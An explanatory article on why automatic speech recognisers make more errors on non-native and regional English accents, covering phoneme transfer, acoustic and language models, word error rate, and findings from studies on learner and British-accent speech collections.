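# Speech recognition and non-native accents: why recognisers fail and how the failure is measured

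## Speech recognisers, accents and word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer program called a recogniser. People use recognisers to dictate letters, caption videos and talk to the assistants on their phones. Some uses require high accuracy. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of doctors who take patient notes by voice and employers who screen job applicants with speech software.

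Developers train a recogniser on a large collection of transcribed recordings. In most English collections, most speakers grew up speaking English, often one of a few well-known varieties such as American English. The same recogniser tends to get more words wrong for someone who learned English at school in Cairo or Seoul. In their textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) name four things that affect how hard speech is to recognise: accent, vocabulary size, noise on the recording, and whether the speaker is addressing a machine or another person.

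### Accents, varieties and speech sounds

A person's first language (L1) is the one they acquired in early childhood, and a second language (L2) is one they learned later. For example, someone who grew up speaking Spanish and started learning English at ten has Spanish as their L1 and English as an L2. A child raised in two languages has two first languages.

Each language has its own set of phonemes, the sound categories that distinguish words. The vowels of "ship" and "sheep" are different phonemes in English, because swapping them changes the word. Spanish has no such pair of vowels, and Arabic has a /b/ but no /p/. *Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury, 2023) notes that a Spanish speaker's "eat" and "it" may therefore sound alike, and an Arabic speaker's "park" may sound like "bark".

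An accent is a systematic way of pronouncing a language. It may come from where the speaker grew up or from a different first language; Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues give Texan English and French-accented Spanish as examples. Everybody therefore has an accent, including newsreaders. A regional variety is a form of a language tied to a place, and it may differ in words and grammar as well as pronunciation. For example, Scots say "outwith" for "outside", and Indians say "prepone" for bringing a meeting forward. Some varieties of Chinese, and some of Arabic, are mutually unintelligible, meaning that their speakers cannot understand each other without prior exposure or study.

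Lexical stress is the greater prominence of one syllable in a word. English speakers produce it by making the syllable louder, longer or higher in pitch, and it helps listeners tell apart some words that share a spelling, such as the noun "REcord" and the verb "reCORD". *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the pair "CONtent", what a box holds, and "conTENT", satisfied. In an unstressed syllable, an English vowel often weakens to schwa, the first sound of "about". This is called vowel reduction. The second vowel of "record" is a schwa in the noun but a full vowel in the verb.

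These terms suit the learner in Madrid but fit much of the English-speaking world badly. Many people in India, Nigeria and Singapore speak English from early childhood, at home or at school, and often alongside another language. Their English has its own settled pronunciation, which children pick up from parents, teachers and friends. Calling it "non-native" treats a regional variety as a faulty copy of British or American English, yet speech collections still do this. L2-ARCTIC, one of the learner collections that El Kheir and colleagues list, groups English speakers whose first language is Hindi with speakers of Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic. The label "L2" does not distinguish a Hindi speaker who has used English since nursery school from one who has used it only since university.

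This makes little difference to the recogniser's accuracy, which depends on how much similar speech its training data contained, but it matters a good deal when deciding who made a mistake. A Singaporean who stresses a word as other Singaporeans do has pronounced it correctly, even if the recogniser transcribes it wrongly.

### From sound to text

A recogniser receives a recording as a series of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second, that trace the sound wave. The program cuts this series into short overlapping frames. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so thirty seconds of audio yield 3,000 frames. For each frame, the program measures the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. Vowels differ in where that energy lies, so "ship" and "sheep" leave different patterns. Jurafsky and Martin report that an average word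 in English conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or 25 frames.

A neural network called the encoder then converts the frames into a shorter series of vectors, lists of numbers that describe each stretch of sound in the light of what comes before and after it. A second network, the decoder, produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the text so far. With X for the audio and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens, the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

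P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

The simplest way to choose a sentence is to take the most probable token each time. But a probable first token can lead to an improbable continuation, so many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences as it goes and picks the one with the best total score at the end.

Some recognisers do without a full decoder. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank at every time step. The program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so it needs a blank between the two n's to produce "dinner" rather than "diner". Given the audio, each step's output is independent of the others, so a plain CTC network learns nothing about which words tend to follow which.

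### The acoustic model and the language model

For decades engineers built recognisers from separate parts. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recounts how the group he led at IBM from 1972 treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The task was to recover the word sequence W that was most probable given the audio X. Bayes' rule turns that probability around:

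P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X)

The audio is the same for every candidate sentence, and so P(X) cannot affect the ranking. The recogniser therefore looks for the W that maximises

P(X|W) × P(W)

IBM gave the two factors the names they still have. The acoustic model, P(X|W), estimates how likely a sequence of words is to produce the recorded sound. The language model, P(W), estimates how likely anyone is to say those words. A pronunciation dictionary linked the two models by spelling out each word in phonemes, and a search program, the decoder in the older sense, combined the models and the dictionary.

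Suppose a speaker says "the ship left the harbour" with a vowel close to that of "sheep", and the acoustic model assigns the sound three times the probability under "sheep" that it does under "ship". If the language model rates the sentence with "ship" fifty times as likely as the one with "sheep", the product of the two models' probabilities still favours "ship" by about seventeen to one. If the language model had rated both sentences equally likely, the recogniser would have chosen "sheep".

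Current end-to-end systems combine the acoustic model and the language model in one network. *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), describes a single model that directly estimates the probability of the text given the audio. Developers train all of it together on transcribed speech, usually without a pronunciation dictionary. A decoder that predicts each token partly from the preceding ones still learns which word sequences are common in its training transcripts, and researchers call this its internal language model. They can estimate it and remove it by dividing the network's P(W|X) by its internal P(W), which leaves something proportional to P(X|W), the old acoustic model. An engineer can then add a language model suited to another subject.

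In an extract that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, Whisper's developers report that early versions tended to write down plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many training transcripts included the speaker's name, so the network's internal language model supplied one even though the audio seldom gave any clue to it.

### Why unfamiliar pronunciations receive low probability

Older acoustic models show why. *Speech Recognition Introduction* (Maas, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, presents them as mixtures of bell curves. Training places each curve's peak where the examples of a sound cluster and sets its width by how much they vary. A vowel near the peak gets a high probability, and one further away gets a lower probability. If nearly all the examples of the "ship" vowel come from Americans, the peak sits on the American vowel. A Spanish speaker's version falls away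 from that peak and gets a lower probability, and it is perhaps nearer to the peak for "sheep".

The pronunciation dictionary also contributed to the problem. If it did not list a speaker's pronunciation of a word, the recogniser had to match the speech to phonemes the speaker had not produced. Prabhavalkar and colleagues include among the weaknesses of such dictionaries that the listed pronunciations may not be the ones people use. End-to-end systems do not need a dictionary, but they have only the pronunciations that occur in their training recordings.

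A neural network also depends on the examples it is trained on. During training, the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these penalties over the whole collection. A group that supplies one hour of speech in a hundred supplies roughly one term in a hundred of that sum, so its pronunciations have little influence on the result where they conflict with the majority's. Because the probabilities at each step add up to one, any probability the right word loses goes to other words, chiefly those whose familiar pronunciation resembles the sound.

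Language-teaching software puts the same effect to use. Many pronunciation tutors compute a "goodness of pronunciation" score, which El Kheir and colleagues define for an intended phoneme p and a stretch of sound O as

GOP(p) = P(O|p) × P(p) / Σ P(O|q) × P(q)

where the sum runs over every phoneme q in the language. Suppose a learner aims at /p/ and the sound fits /b/ four times as well, with no other phoneme in the running and both equally common. The score for /p/ is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Scores of this family became popular because they agree well with human ratings, and the software needs only an acoustic model of the target language, with no knowledge of the learner's own. That is fairly direct evidence that such models give lower probability to pronunciations that listeners judge to be further from the norm. A tutor program depends on the low score to flag an error. A recogniser should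 write the intended word in spite of it.

The early IBM work avoided the problem of accents by its choice of speakers. Native speakers of American English read the first test sentences in a sound-proofed room. For Tangora, the dictation system that followed, Jelinek and his colleagues trained a separate acoustic model for each user, so each model was also fitted to that user's accent. Accents became a problem for recognisers that are trained on one set of recordings and have to serve everybody.

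### Counting the errors

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, a text that a person has made from the same recording. A program lines up the two so as to need the fewest changes, then counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). With N words in the reference transcript, the word error rate is

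WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Take an invented sentence of ten words, "they want to live in the city until next March".

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | they | want | to | live | in | the | city | until | – | next | March |
| Output | they | want | to | leave | in | – | city | until | the | next | March |
| Error | | | | S | | D | | | I | | |

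One substitution, one deletion and one insertion make three errors over ten words, a WER of 30%. All three count equally, although replacing "live" with "leave" changes the meaning and the two errors involving "the" do not. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives more weight to important words but have struggled to agree on one that works for every application.

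WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but not as reference words. If the speaker says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes it is", two insertions over one reference word give a WER of 200%.

Before counting errors, researchers usually normalise both texts so that differences in spelling are not counted as recognition errors. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, remove punctuation and capital letters, change "zero" to "0", standardise spellings and drop fillers such as "um". Their public ranking covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe, an encoder-decoder system of the kind described above, had the lowest average WER on short English recordings, at 5.42%, or about one error for every eighteen words. The highest-ranked CTC system came 34th but ran about five times as fast. These averages pool all the speakers in the test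 recordings, so they cannot show how the errors were distributed among speakers.

Word error rate also depends on the style of speech. Read speech, which people produce from a given text, is easier to recognise than spontaneous speech, which they compose while talking. Jurafsky and Martin give the best systems of 2023–24 an error rate of 1.4% on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and 11% on phone calls between family members. A comparison between two accents therefore means little if one group read aloud and the other chatted. LibriSpeech's makers ran a recogniser trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal* over every speaker and put the half with fewer errors into "clean", so that part has better recordings and accents closer to American English than the rest.

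For Chinese and Japanese, which writers set down without spaces between words, researchers mostly use the character error rate (CER). The formula is the same, with characters in place of words:

CER = 100% × (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the reference transcript

In Mandarin, 买 (mǎi, "buy") and 卖 (mài, "sell") differ only in tone. If a speaker says 我要买书, "I want to buy books", and the recogniser writes 我要卖书, "I want to sell books", one of the four characters is wrong and the character error rate (CER) is 25%.

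## How substituted sounds become wrong words

Recognisers often mistranscribe a learner's words because the learner's first language lacks a contrast between two English phonemes. The speaker produces a sound near the boundary between the two, or on the wrong side of it. The recogniser then assigns a higher probability to a word that fits the sound better, and the decoder outputs that word unless the rest of the sentence favours the intended one strongly enough.

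### What speakers carry over

People carry habits from one language into another, which linguists call transfer. French has the vowel of "sheep" but not the vowel of "ship", so French learners of English often say "sheep" for both. Japanese speakers make the same substitution, according to Tuttösi's doctoral thesis *I Know You're Listening* (2025), and many Mandarin speakers use a single Mandarin vowel for the two words. English speakers have similar trouble in French, which distinguishes the vowel of "tout" from that of "tu". Some of them pronounce "beaucoup" ("a lot") as "beau cul" ("nice backside").

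Enough of a speaker's first language carries over into their English to mislead software that identifies which language a person is speaking. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) reports tests of one such program, MMS-LID-4017, on accented English. The program labelled 93% of the clips in the ALLSSTAR collection as English, but only 57% of those in L2-ARCTIC and 14% of those in Svarah, a collection of English spoken in India. Most of its wrong answers were the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one, such as Punjabi or Telugu for Hindi speakers and Catalan for Spanish speakers.

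Whisper's average penalty per token, calculated as in training, rose across the same collections in the same order. It was 0.90 on native English, 1.03 on ALLSSTAR, 1.51 on L2-ARCTIC and 1.80 on Svarah, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.41, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.17 for the correct token. The collections also differ in their sentences and recording conditions, so accent may not account for the whole drop in probability.

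*Discrete Tokens Exhibit Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit* (2025) isolates the effect of a speaker's first language. It tests recognisers that sort short stretches of speech into 2,000 sound clusters and then turn the clusters into text. All of them learned to produce text from the native English readings in LibriSpeech, and they differed only in the language used to form the clusters, which was English, Japanese, Chinese or Spanish. When one of these was the speaker's first language, the recogniser was most accurate with clusters from that language. For Arabic and Hindi speakers, whose languages supplied no clusters, Spanish clusters worked best. Clusters formed from Spanish presumably place the boundaries between sounds roughly where Spanish speakers do, so they suit Spanish speakers' English.

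### Weighing the sound against the sentence

Suppose a French speaker says "the ship sank" with a vowel that favours "sheep" four to one. The sentence favours "ship", say by twenty to one. Writing X for the audio, as before, and taking the ratio of the two words' probabilities gives

P(ship | X) / P(sheep | X) = [P(X | ship) / P(X | sheep)] × [P(ship) / P(sheep)] = 1/4 × 20 = 5

Suppose a speaker says "ship" with a vowel that favours "sheep" four to one, but the context, including the word "sank", favours "ship" twenty to one. The combined odds favour "ship" five to one, so the transcript is correct. Had the vowel favoured "ship" four to one, the odds would have been eighty to one. If the recogniser also gets "sank" wrong, and the context now favours "ship" by only three to one, the odds favour "sheep" four to three. One unfamiliar sound can therefore contribute to errors in the words around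 it. An end-to-end network does not compute the two ratios separately, but it weighs sound against context in a similar way.

Names, numbers and one-word commands get little help from context. If somebody says only "ship" to a voice menu where "ship" and "sheep" are equally likely, the context ratio is one to one and "sheep" is favoured by the full four to one. "Hill" and "Heal" are both possible surnames, so "Mr" before the name does not separate them. "Fifteen" without its last consonant sounds close to "fifty", and either may be a seat number. *SW-ASR* (2026), which describes a recogniser for single words, identifies the lack of grammatical and semantic cues as the particular difficulty of the task. *You don't understand me!* (2024) notes that when non-native speakers of Swedish give short replies such as "yes" or "what?", the recogniser may produce no text at all.

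More training on accented speech can solve only part of this problem. If a French speaker pronounces both "ship" and "sheep" as "sheep", the vowel can't distinguish them. A recogniser trained on French accents would treat that vowel as equally likely under either word and use the rest of the sentence to choose, which favours "ship" by twenty to one in the example. If the word were spoken alone, the recogniser could only guess. But if a speaker pronounces both vowels unusually while keeping them distinct, a recogniser with enough examples can learn to tell them apart.

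In *You Sound a Little Tense*, Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested how well a recogniser distinguishes similar words when the rest of the sentence gives no clue. They put words from pairs such as "peel" and "pill" into neutral sentences such as "She kept mentioning cot during the conversation". A synthetic American voice read 72 of these sentences to a medium-sized version of Whisper, which got 21.4% of the test words wrong. In 71% of those errors it wrote the other member of the pair, usually "pill" for "peel" rather than the reverse. The percentages imply a small sample, with about 21 errors in 98 words. The voice had no foreign accent, so any errors caused by a learner's vowels would be additional.

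In ordinary sentences, recognisers rely heavily on context. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent recognisers on recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. They replaced the audio of a single word or short phrase with silence and compared the probability of the right words before and after. Depending on the system, 33–49% of the single words that it had recognised correctly kept at least half their probability without their own sound. When the recognisers transcribed the edited recordings, words and phrases that depended weakly on their own audio still came out right 69–96% of the time, against 2.5–17% for the rest. Sounds in neighbouring words may have helped, so the result may not be due to grammar and meaning alone. The experiment did not compare accents, but it suggests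 that many mispronounced words come out right because the recogniser barely depends on the sound that the speaker changed.

A recogniser can get most words right and still miss nearly half the names. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested recognisers on conversations with English learners from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Parakeet, a small system that their language-learning company had been using, had word error rates of 13–21% but reproduced only 54–55% of the names, while Whisper reproduced 77–79%. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the reference transcripts and people checked only 750 of them, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

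Technical vocabulary follows the same pattern. In *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several accents, Whisper's smallest version made 35 errors in 117 occurrences of specialist words (about 30%) and 62 in 966 occurrences of grammatical words (about 6%). Neither test included a native group for comparison. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe proper nouns as a general weakness of end-to-end recognisers, so some of the difficulty would remain even without an accent.

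### Twenty-four speakers and one recogniser

A recogniser that relies on context hides much of an accent's effect on it. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, therefore chose wav2vec 2.0 with no word-level language model. This network was trained first on unlabelled speech and then on 100 hours of transcribed speech from LibriSpeech. It can write words that do not exist, and its spelling often follows the sound. When a Mandarin speaker read "It was simple in its way and no virtue of his", the output had "simbol" for "simple", "ease" for "his" and an extra "a" before "no".

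The recordings came from L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 people read aloud, two male and two female native speakers each of Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen used the part in which human annotators had marked every phoneme that a speaker added, dropped or replaced. That part contains 3,599 utterances and nearly 220 minutes of speech.

The researchers converted both the sentence each speaker had read and the recogniser's output into phonemes, using a dictionary of American pronunciations and a program that guessed the pronunciation of non-words. Then they lined up the two strings of phonemes. Counting edits alone does not show which sound replaced which. For example, "his" can become "ease" in two edits, either by dropping the "h" and changing the vowel or by turning the "h" into a vowel and dropping the original vowel. The researchers gave likelier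 changes a smaller penalty, so the alignment program chose the dropped "h" and the changed vowel.

The counts for each speaker filled a confusion matrix, a table of 40 rows and 40 columns, one for each phoneme and one for "nothing", which records additions and omissions. For one Hindi speaker, the largest count was for "t" transcribed as "d". English speakers begin a word like "ten" with a puff of air after the "t". This speaker left out the puff or curled the tongue back, and the recogniser transcribed the sound as "d" because it had been trained on few such examples. Hindi has its own "t" and "d" sounds, so the speaker was probably keeping the two apart. If so, training the recogniser on more examples of this "t" should help.

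O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen then treated each matrix as a list of 1,600 numbers and had a clustering program divide the 24 lists into six groups, without giving it the speakers' first languages. Speakers with the same first language tended to appear near one another. The evidence is a plot of a small sample rather than a count of misplaced speakers, but it indicates that people who share a first language make similar errors, so a fix that helps one Korean speaker may help others.

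They also compared the recogniser with the human annotators, sound by sound. The table gives seven of their eighteen comparisons, from sounds where the recogniser did worse to sounds where the annotators were stricter.

| First language | English sound | Recognised correctly | Annotator judged correct | Usual substitute in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | "oy" in "boy" | 57.5% | 95.0% | vowel of "buy" |
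| Arabic | "e" in "bet" | 74.8% | 89.0% | vowel of "bit" |
| Arabic | "p" | 76.0% | 71.4% | "b" |
| Korean | "th" in "thin" | 75.0% | 75.4% | "s" |
| Mandarin | "th" in "thin" | 70.2% | 50.9% | "s" |
| Hindi | "th" in "thin" | 71.8% | 41.4% | "t" |
| Spanish | "th" in "thin" | 74.1% | 39.7% | "t" |

The annotators accepted nearly every "oy" from the Hindi speakers, but the recogniser missed more than two in five. "Oy" is a rare vowel, and the percentages suggest there were only about forty examples, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. The annotators rejected three in five of the Spanish speakers' "th" sounds, but the recogniser still produced a word containing "th" three times out of four. The most common substitute was the same for the annotators and the recogniser in fourteen of the eighteen comparisons.

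This may be partly because the method infers sounds from spelling. If a Spanish speaker says "tink" and the recogniser writes "think", the method counts the "th" as recognised. Even without a word-level language model, wav2vec 2.0 has learned a good deal about which strings of letters form words. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) describes tests with words whose last consonant had changed under the influence of the next word. The network tended to restore the intended word when the change produced a non-word, but when it produced another real word, the network mostly wrote that one, even if it didn't fit the sense of the sentence. So the network can recover "think" from "tink", which is not an English word, but is more likely to write "buy" when a speaker says "boy" with the vowel of "buy".

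The network also uses neighbouring sounds to identify a consonant. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), researchers played it a series of consonants that went in steps from "l" to "r". The network began classifying the consonant as "r" at step four when it followed a "t", but only at step six when it followed an "s", because English words begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr".

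A recogniser may therefore get more words wrong in an accent that listeners barely notice than in one they find strong. The pronunciation scores used in tutoring software agree well with human ratings overall, but the two can differ widely for a single sound. Drilling a Spanish speaker on "th" would improve their dictation results less than the annotators' marks suggest. Few teachers would think of correcting the Hindi speaker's "oy", though it may cause many errors.

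### Clusters, final consonants and added vowels

Speakers also carry over their first language's rules about which sounds can occur together. English allows long consonant clusters, as in "street" and "sixth", but many languages do not. A speaker may drop a consonant from a cluster or add a vowel to break it up.

A dropped, added or substituted sound does not always produce the same kind of word error. Dropping the last consonant of "find" gives "fine", which counts as one word substitution even though the speaker only omitted a sound. Dropping the last sound of "walked" gives "walk", which changes the tense. An added vowel, however, can become an added word, as probably happened with the Mandarin speaker's "and a no virtue".

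*Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes* (Choe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the structure of a speaker's first language predicts such errors. The researchers ran 1,227 recordings through Otter, a commercial transcription service that also captions video meetings live. Every speaker read the same 77-word passage, so vocabulary could not explain differences between groups. The researchers then converted the word errors into phonemes, which gave them 2,382 consonant substitutions to study.

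Researchers sorted 22 first languages by whether a syllable may begin or end with a consonant cluster. Speakers of languages classified as allowing neither, including Mandarin, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, had about 0.43 more cluster errors each than the average across the language types (p = 0.002). Speakers of languages that allow clusters in only one position did not differ reliably from speakers of languages that allow them in both. Cluster errors included both lost consonants and added ones, as when "ask" was transcribed as "asked".

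They made a similar prediction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that helps distinguish "bag" from "back". Speakers whose first language handles this contrast as English does had about 0.4 fewer voicing errors than average. This group included speakers of German and Swiss German as well as native English speakers, who contributed to its good result. Mandarin and Cantonese distinguish such consonants by a puff of air instead, and their speakers had about 0.3 more voicing errors than average, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

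Choe and colleagues plotted where in the range of possible vowels Otter made errors. The errors clustered where the speaker's first language makes fewer distinctions than English. Vietnamese and Thai, for example, have no separate "ship" and "sheep" vowels, and their speakers' errors lay in that region. Otter transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab", changing the vowel of "thick", moving the first "s" of "slabs" into the previous word and dropping the final consonant. It transcribed an Arabic speaker's "Stella" as "stealer". The researchers assigned languages to regions of error from the plots, so the vowel results give the prediction less rigorous support than the consonant counts do.

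Their classification counts Spanish among the languages that allow clusters at both ends of a syllable, but no Spanish word begins with "s" plus another consonant, so Spanish speakers often say "estreet" for "street". Masson and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Investigating the Use of Synthetic Speech Data*, looked for that added "e" in the output of wav2vec 2.0. They used the four Spanish speakers in L2-ARCTIC and two kinds of artificial speech. They made the first kind by having a synthetic Spanish voice read English sentences as if they were Spanish, and the second by altering the phonemes before synthesis, for instance by adding an "e" before each initial "s" cluster.

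| Speech | Vowel in the output, after a consonant | Vowel in the output, after a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| Synthetic Spanish voice | 18% | 2.4% |
| Synthetic speech with an added "e" | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The added vowel appeared in the output mainly when the previous word ended in a consonant, as in "big street", where four consonants in a row are hard for a Spanish speaker. After a vowel, as in "the street", speakers need it less. The low rates have two causes that are hard to separate. Masson and Carson-Berndsen listened to the natural recordings and found that speakers pronounced the difficult sequences with special care, as people reading aloud may do. The recogniser also left out some vowels that were audible. In a sample of 100 altered recordings, a listener could hear the "e" in 56, and the recogniser wrote it in 21.

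The artificial recordings reproduced substituted sounds better than added vowels. Spanish speakers tend to merge "b" and "v", and the recogniser confused the two in the natural recordings and in both artificial sets. Researchers can therefore use synthetic voices to test how a recogniser handles a particular substitution, but the voices are a poor guide to how often real speakers add a vowel.

### From non-words to plausible sentences

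A misspelling such as "simbol" is easy to spot in a transcript, but a recogniser with a strong internal language model more often makes errors that read well. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025) reports that on Akan, a language of Ghana, wav2vec 2.0 made obvious errors, while Whisper often wrote fluent text with the wrong meaning. The paper rates the fluent errors as the greater risk in medical and legal work because nothing prompts anyone to check them.

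*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on accented English. It compared wav2vec 2.0, three sizes of Whisper, and five newer recognisers whose decoder is a large language model already trained on written text. The test material included 511 sentences read by volunteers who described their accent as Indian. On these sentences, Whisper large-v3 substituted fewer words than Whisper small (8.3% against 12.9%) but inserted more (9.6% against 3.2%), so its word error rate was higher, at 19.0% against 17.6%. On American accents, large-v3's insertions stayed below 1%.

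Of large-v3's insertions on the Indian accents, 43% came from repeating a phrase in a loop, 48% were grammatical padding, and 9% were invented content. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the output was "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". This keeps some of the sounds and much of the rhythm, and it is a far more common sentence.

A stronger language model does not always insert more invented words. All five recognisers with a large language model kept insertions below 3.1% on the same sentences, and these were mostly harmless function words, such as a stray "the". One of them, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 7.8% on the Indian accents, against 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0. The systems also differ in their training recordings, so the decoder cannot explain the whole improvement, but it clearly did not prevent it. Newer systems make fewer errors,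 but the errors have shifted from non-words to plausible words, which are harder to spot. The evidence for this shift comes from comparing separate studies, because Ginjala and colleagues did not count non-words.

### British accents and the same mechanism

If these errors arise because a pronunciation is rare in the training data, they should also affect people who speak English as a first language. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, studied thirteen British-born men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, all with non-standard British accents. Four came from white British families, and nine were of Punjabi background. They recorded each man in conversation in a quiet room and transcribed five minutes of his speech with CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper that aims for word-for-word accuracy.

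Harrington and colleagues found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions made up 59%, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. They counted a misheard phrase as one substitution even if it covered several words, so these figures do not convert directly into word error rates. They then compared each substitution with the spoken words in sound and meaning. About 64% sounded similar to the spoken words and another 5% sounded identical, like "breaks" for "brakes". The other 31% sounded little or nothing like them, often because the speaker had hesitated or used non-standard grammar, or because the recogniser had made another error nearby.

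The errors look much like those for second-language speakers. "Leicester" became "less time" and "Gurmukhi", the script in which Sikhs write Punjabi, became "good monkey". The recogniser again did badly on names that could not be predicted from the rest of the sentence, getting "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13.

The thirteen speakers were not compared with a standard-accented group, so the 10% does not measure how much their accents contributed. Harrington and colleagues cite two earlier studies of regional accents in England. Harrington (2023) compared West Yorkshire speakers with speakers of standard southern English. Most errors for the southern group were deletions, while most for the Yorkshire group were substitutions, often traceable to the accent, such as "Giza" for "dessert". Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) traced most of the errors in Newcastle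 English to pronunciation, including local vowels and the catch in the throat that replaces some consonants. Regional accents can therefore cause the same kind of error as second-language accents, because both can contain sounds that are rare in a recogniser's training data.

Only 11.5% of the substitutions preserved the speaker's meaning. About half made sense in their sentence, and 26.5% both made sense and sounded right while changing what the person had said. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". By these figures, such errors occurred about three times per minute of speech. CrisperWhisper also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out.

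The researchers themselves judged what made sense, and another team might judge some cases differently. They made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output by hand over several rounds. In the early rounds they missed several of its errors, despite their training in phonetics, because reading the output had influenced what they heard.

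## How misplaced stress affects recognition

A learner of English may get every consonant right and still stress the wrong syllable. This usually changes the vowels too, so part of the error reaches the recogniser as phoneme substitutions. Misplaced stress also changes the length, loudness and pitch of syllables, but it is much less clear whether recognisers respond to those changes.

### How English marks stress

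Length, loudness, pitch and vowel quality all help mark a stressed syllable, but some are more reliable than others. *How does a deep neural network look at lexical stress in English* (Allouche, Asael and colleagues, 2026) compared the two vowels in about 17,900 recordings of two-syllable words. The ratio of the first vowel's loudness to the second's was about twice as high in words stressed on the first syllable as in words stressed on the second. The ratio of their lengths was about one and a half times as high.

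These signals also vary for reasons other than stress. Syllables lengthen when a person talks slowly, and pitch follows the melody of the sentence. *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz, 2025) reports that length, loudness and pitch each gave poor results alone in distinguishing stressed from unstressed vowels in short English sentences.

Vowel quality is a better guide to stress, because an English schwa is never stressed. According to research reviewed in *Vowel Quality and Direction of Stress Shift in a Predictive Model* (2021), native English speakers attend to vowel quality before length, loudness or pitch. They tend to hear any full vowel as stressed, even the unstressed first vowel of "audition".

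### Why learners stress other syllables

Polish speakers nearly always stress the second-last syllable of a word, and Hungarian speakers the first. Mandarin and Thai distinguish words by tone instead, Japanese uses pitch accent, and French and Korean have no clear equivalent of word stress. Speakers of these languages have to learn that English stress varies from word to word, and where it falls in each one.

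Spanish stress also varies from word to word, but Spanish speakers do not weaken their unstressed vowels to signal it. A Spanish speaker of English may therefore stress the right syllable and still pronounce a full vowel where a recogniser's training data mostly has a schwa.

Some learners also have trouble hearing the difference. French speakers learning Spanish do so badly at this that researchers call it stress "deafness". Others guess from related words, stressing "economics" on the second syllable because "economy" is stressed there.

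*Detection of Lexical Stress Errors in Non-Native (L2) English* (Korzekwa, Barra-Chicote and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Polish speaker who stressed the first syllable of "garage", as in the similar Polish word. Americans stress the second syllable and weaken the first vowel, but many British speakers also say "GARage". By one count, about 930 words, or 1.7% of English words with more than one syllable, are stressed differently in American and British English. Bauer (2025) writes in *The paradox of stress in English* that native speakers also vary in their word stress and make mistakes with it.

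### One word, syllable by syllable

Suppose a learner knows the word "majestic" and stresses "majesty" in the same place.

| | First syllable | Second syllable | Third syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard "MAjesty" | vowel of "mad", stressed | schwa | "tee" |
| Learner's "maJESty" | schwa | vowel of "jest", stressed | "tee" |
| Change in the vowel | full to weak | weak to full | none |

The learner has replaced two of the word's seven phonemes. This is typical because English tends to alternate strong and weak syllables, so when the stress moves, one vowel weakens and a neighbouring one becomes full.

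The new string of sounds is also close to another word. If each phoneme added, dropped or replaced counts as one edit, "maJESty" is two edits from "majesty" and two from "majestic". A recogniser that compared only phonemes and weighted every edit equally would score the two words the same, and could choose between them only by using the rest of the sentence.

The last vowel of "therapy" is already full, so a speaker can say "theraPY" by changing only the length, loudness and pitch of the syllables. Because the phonemes stay the same, this shift would not affect a recogniser that worked from phonemes alone. A modern recogniser takes in the sound itself, including the shift, so it could in principle respond to it.

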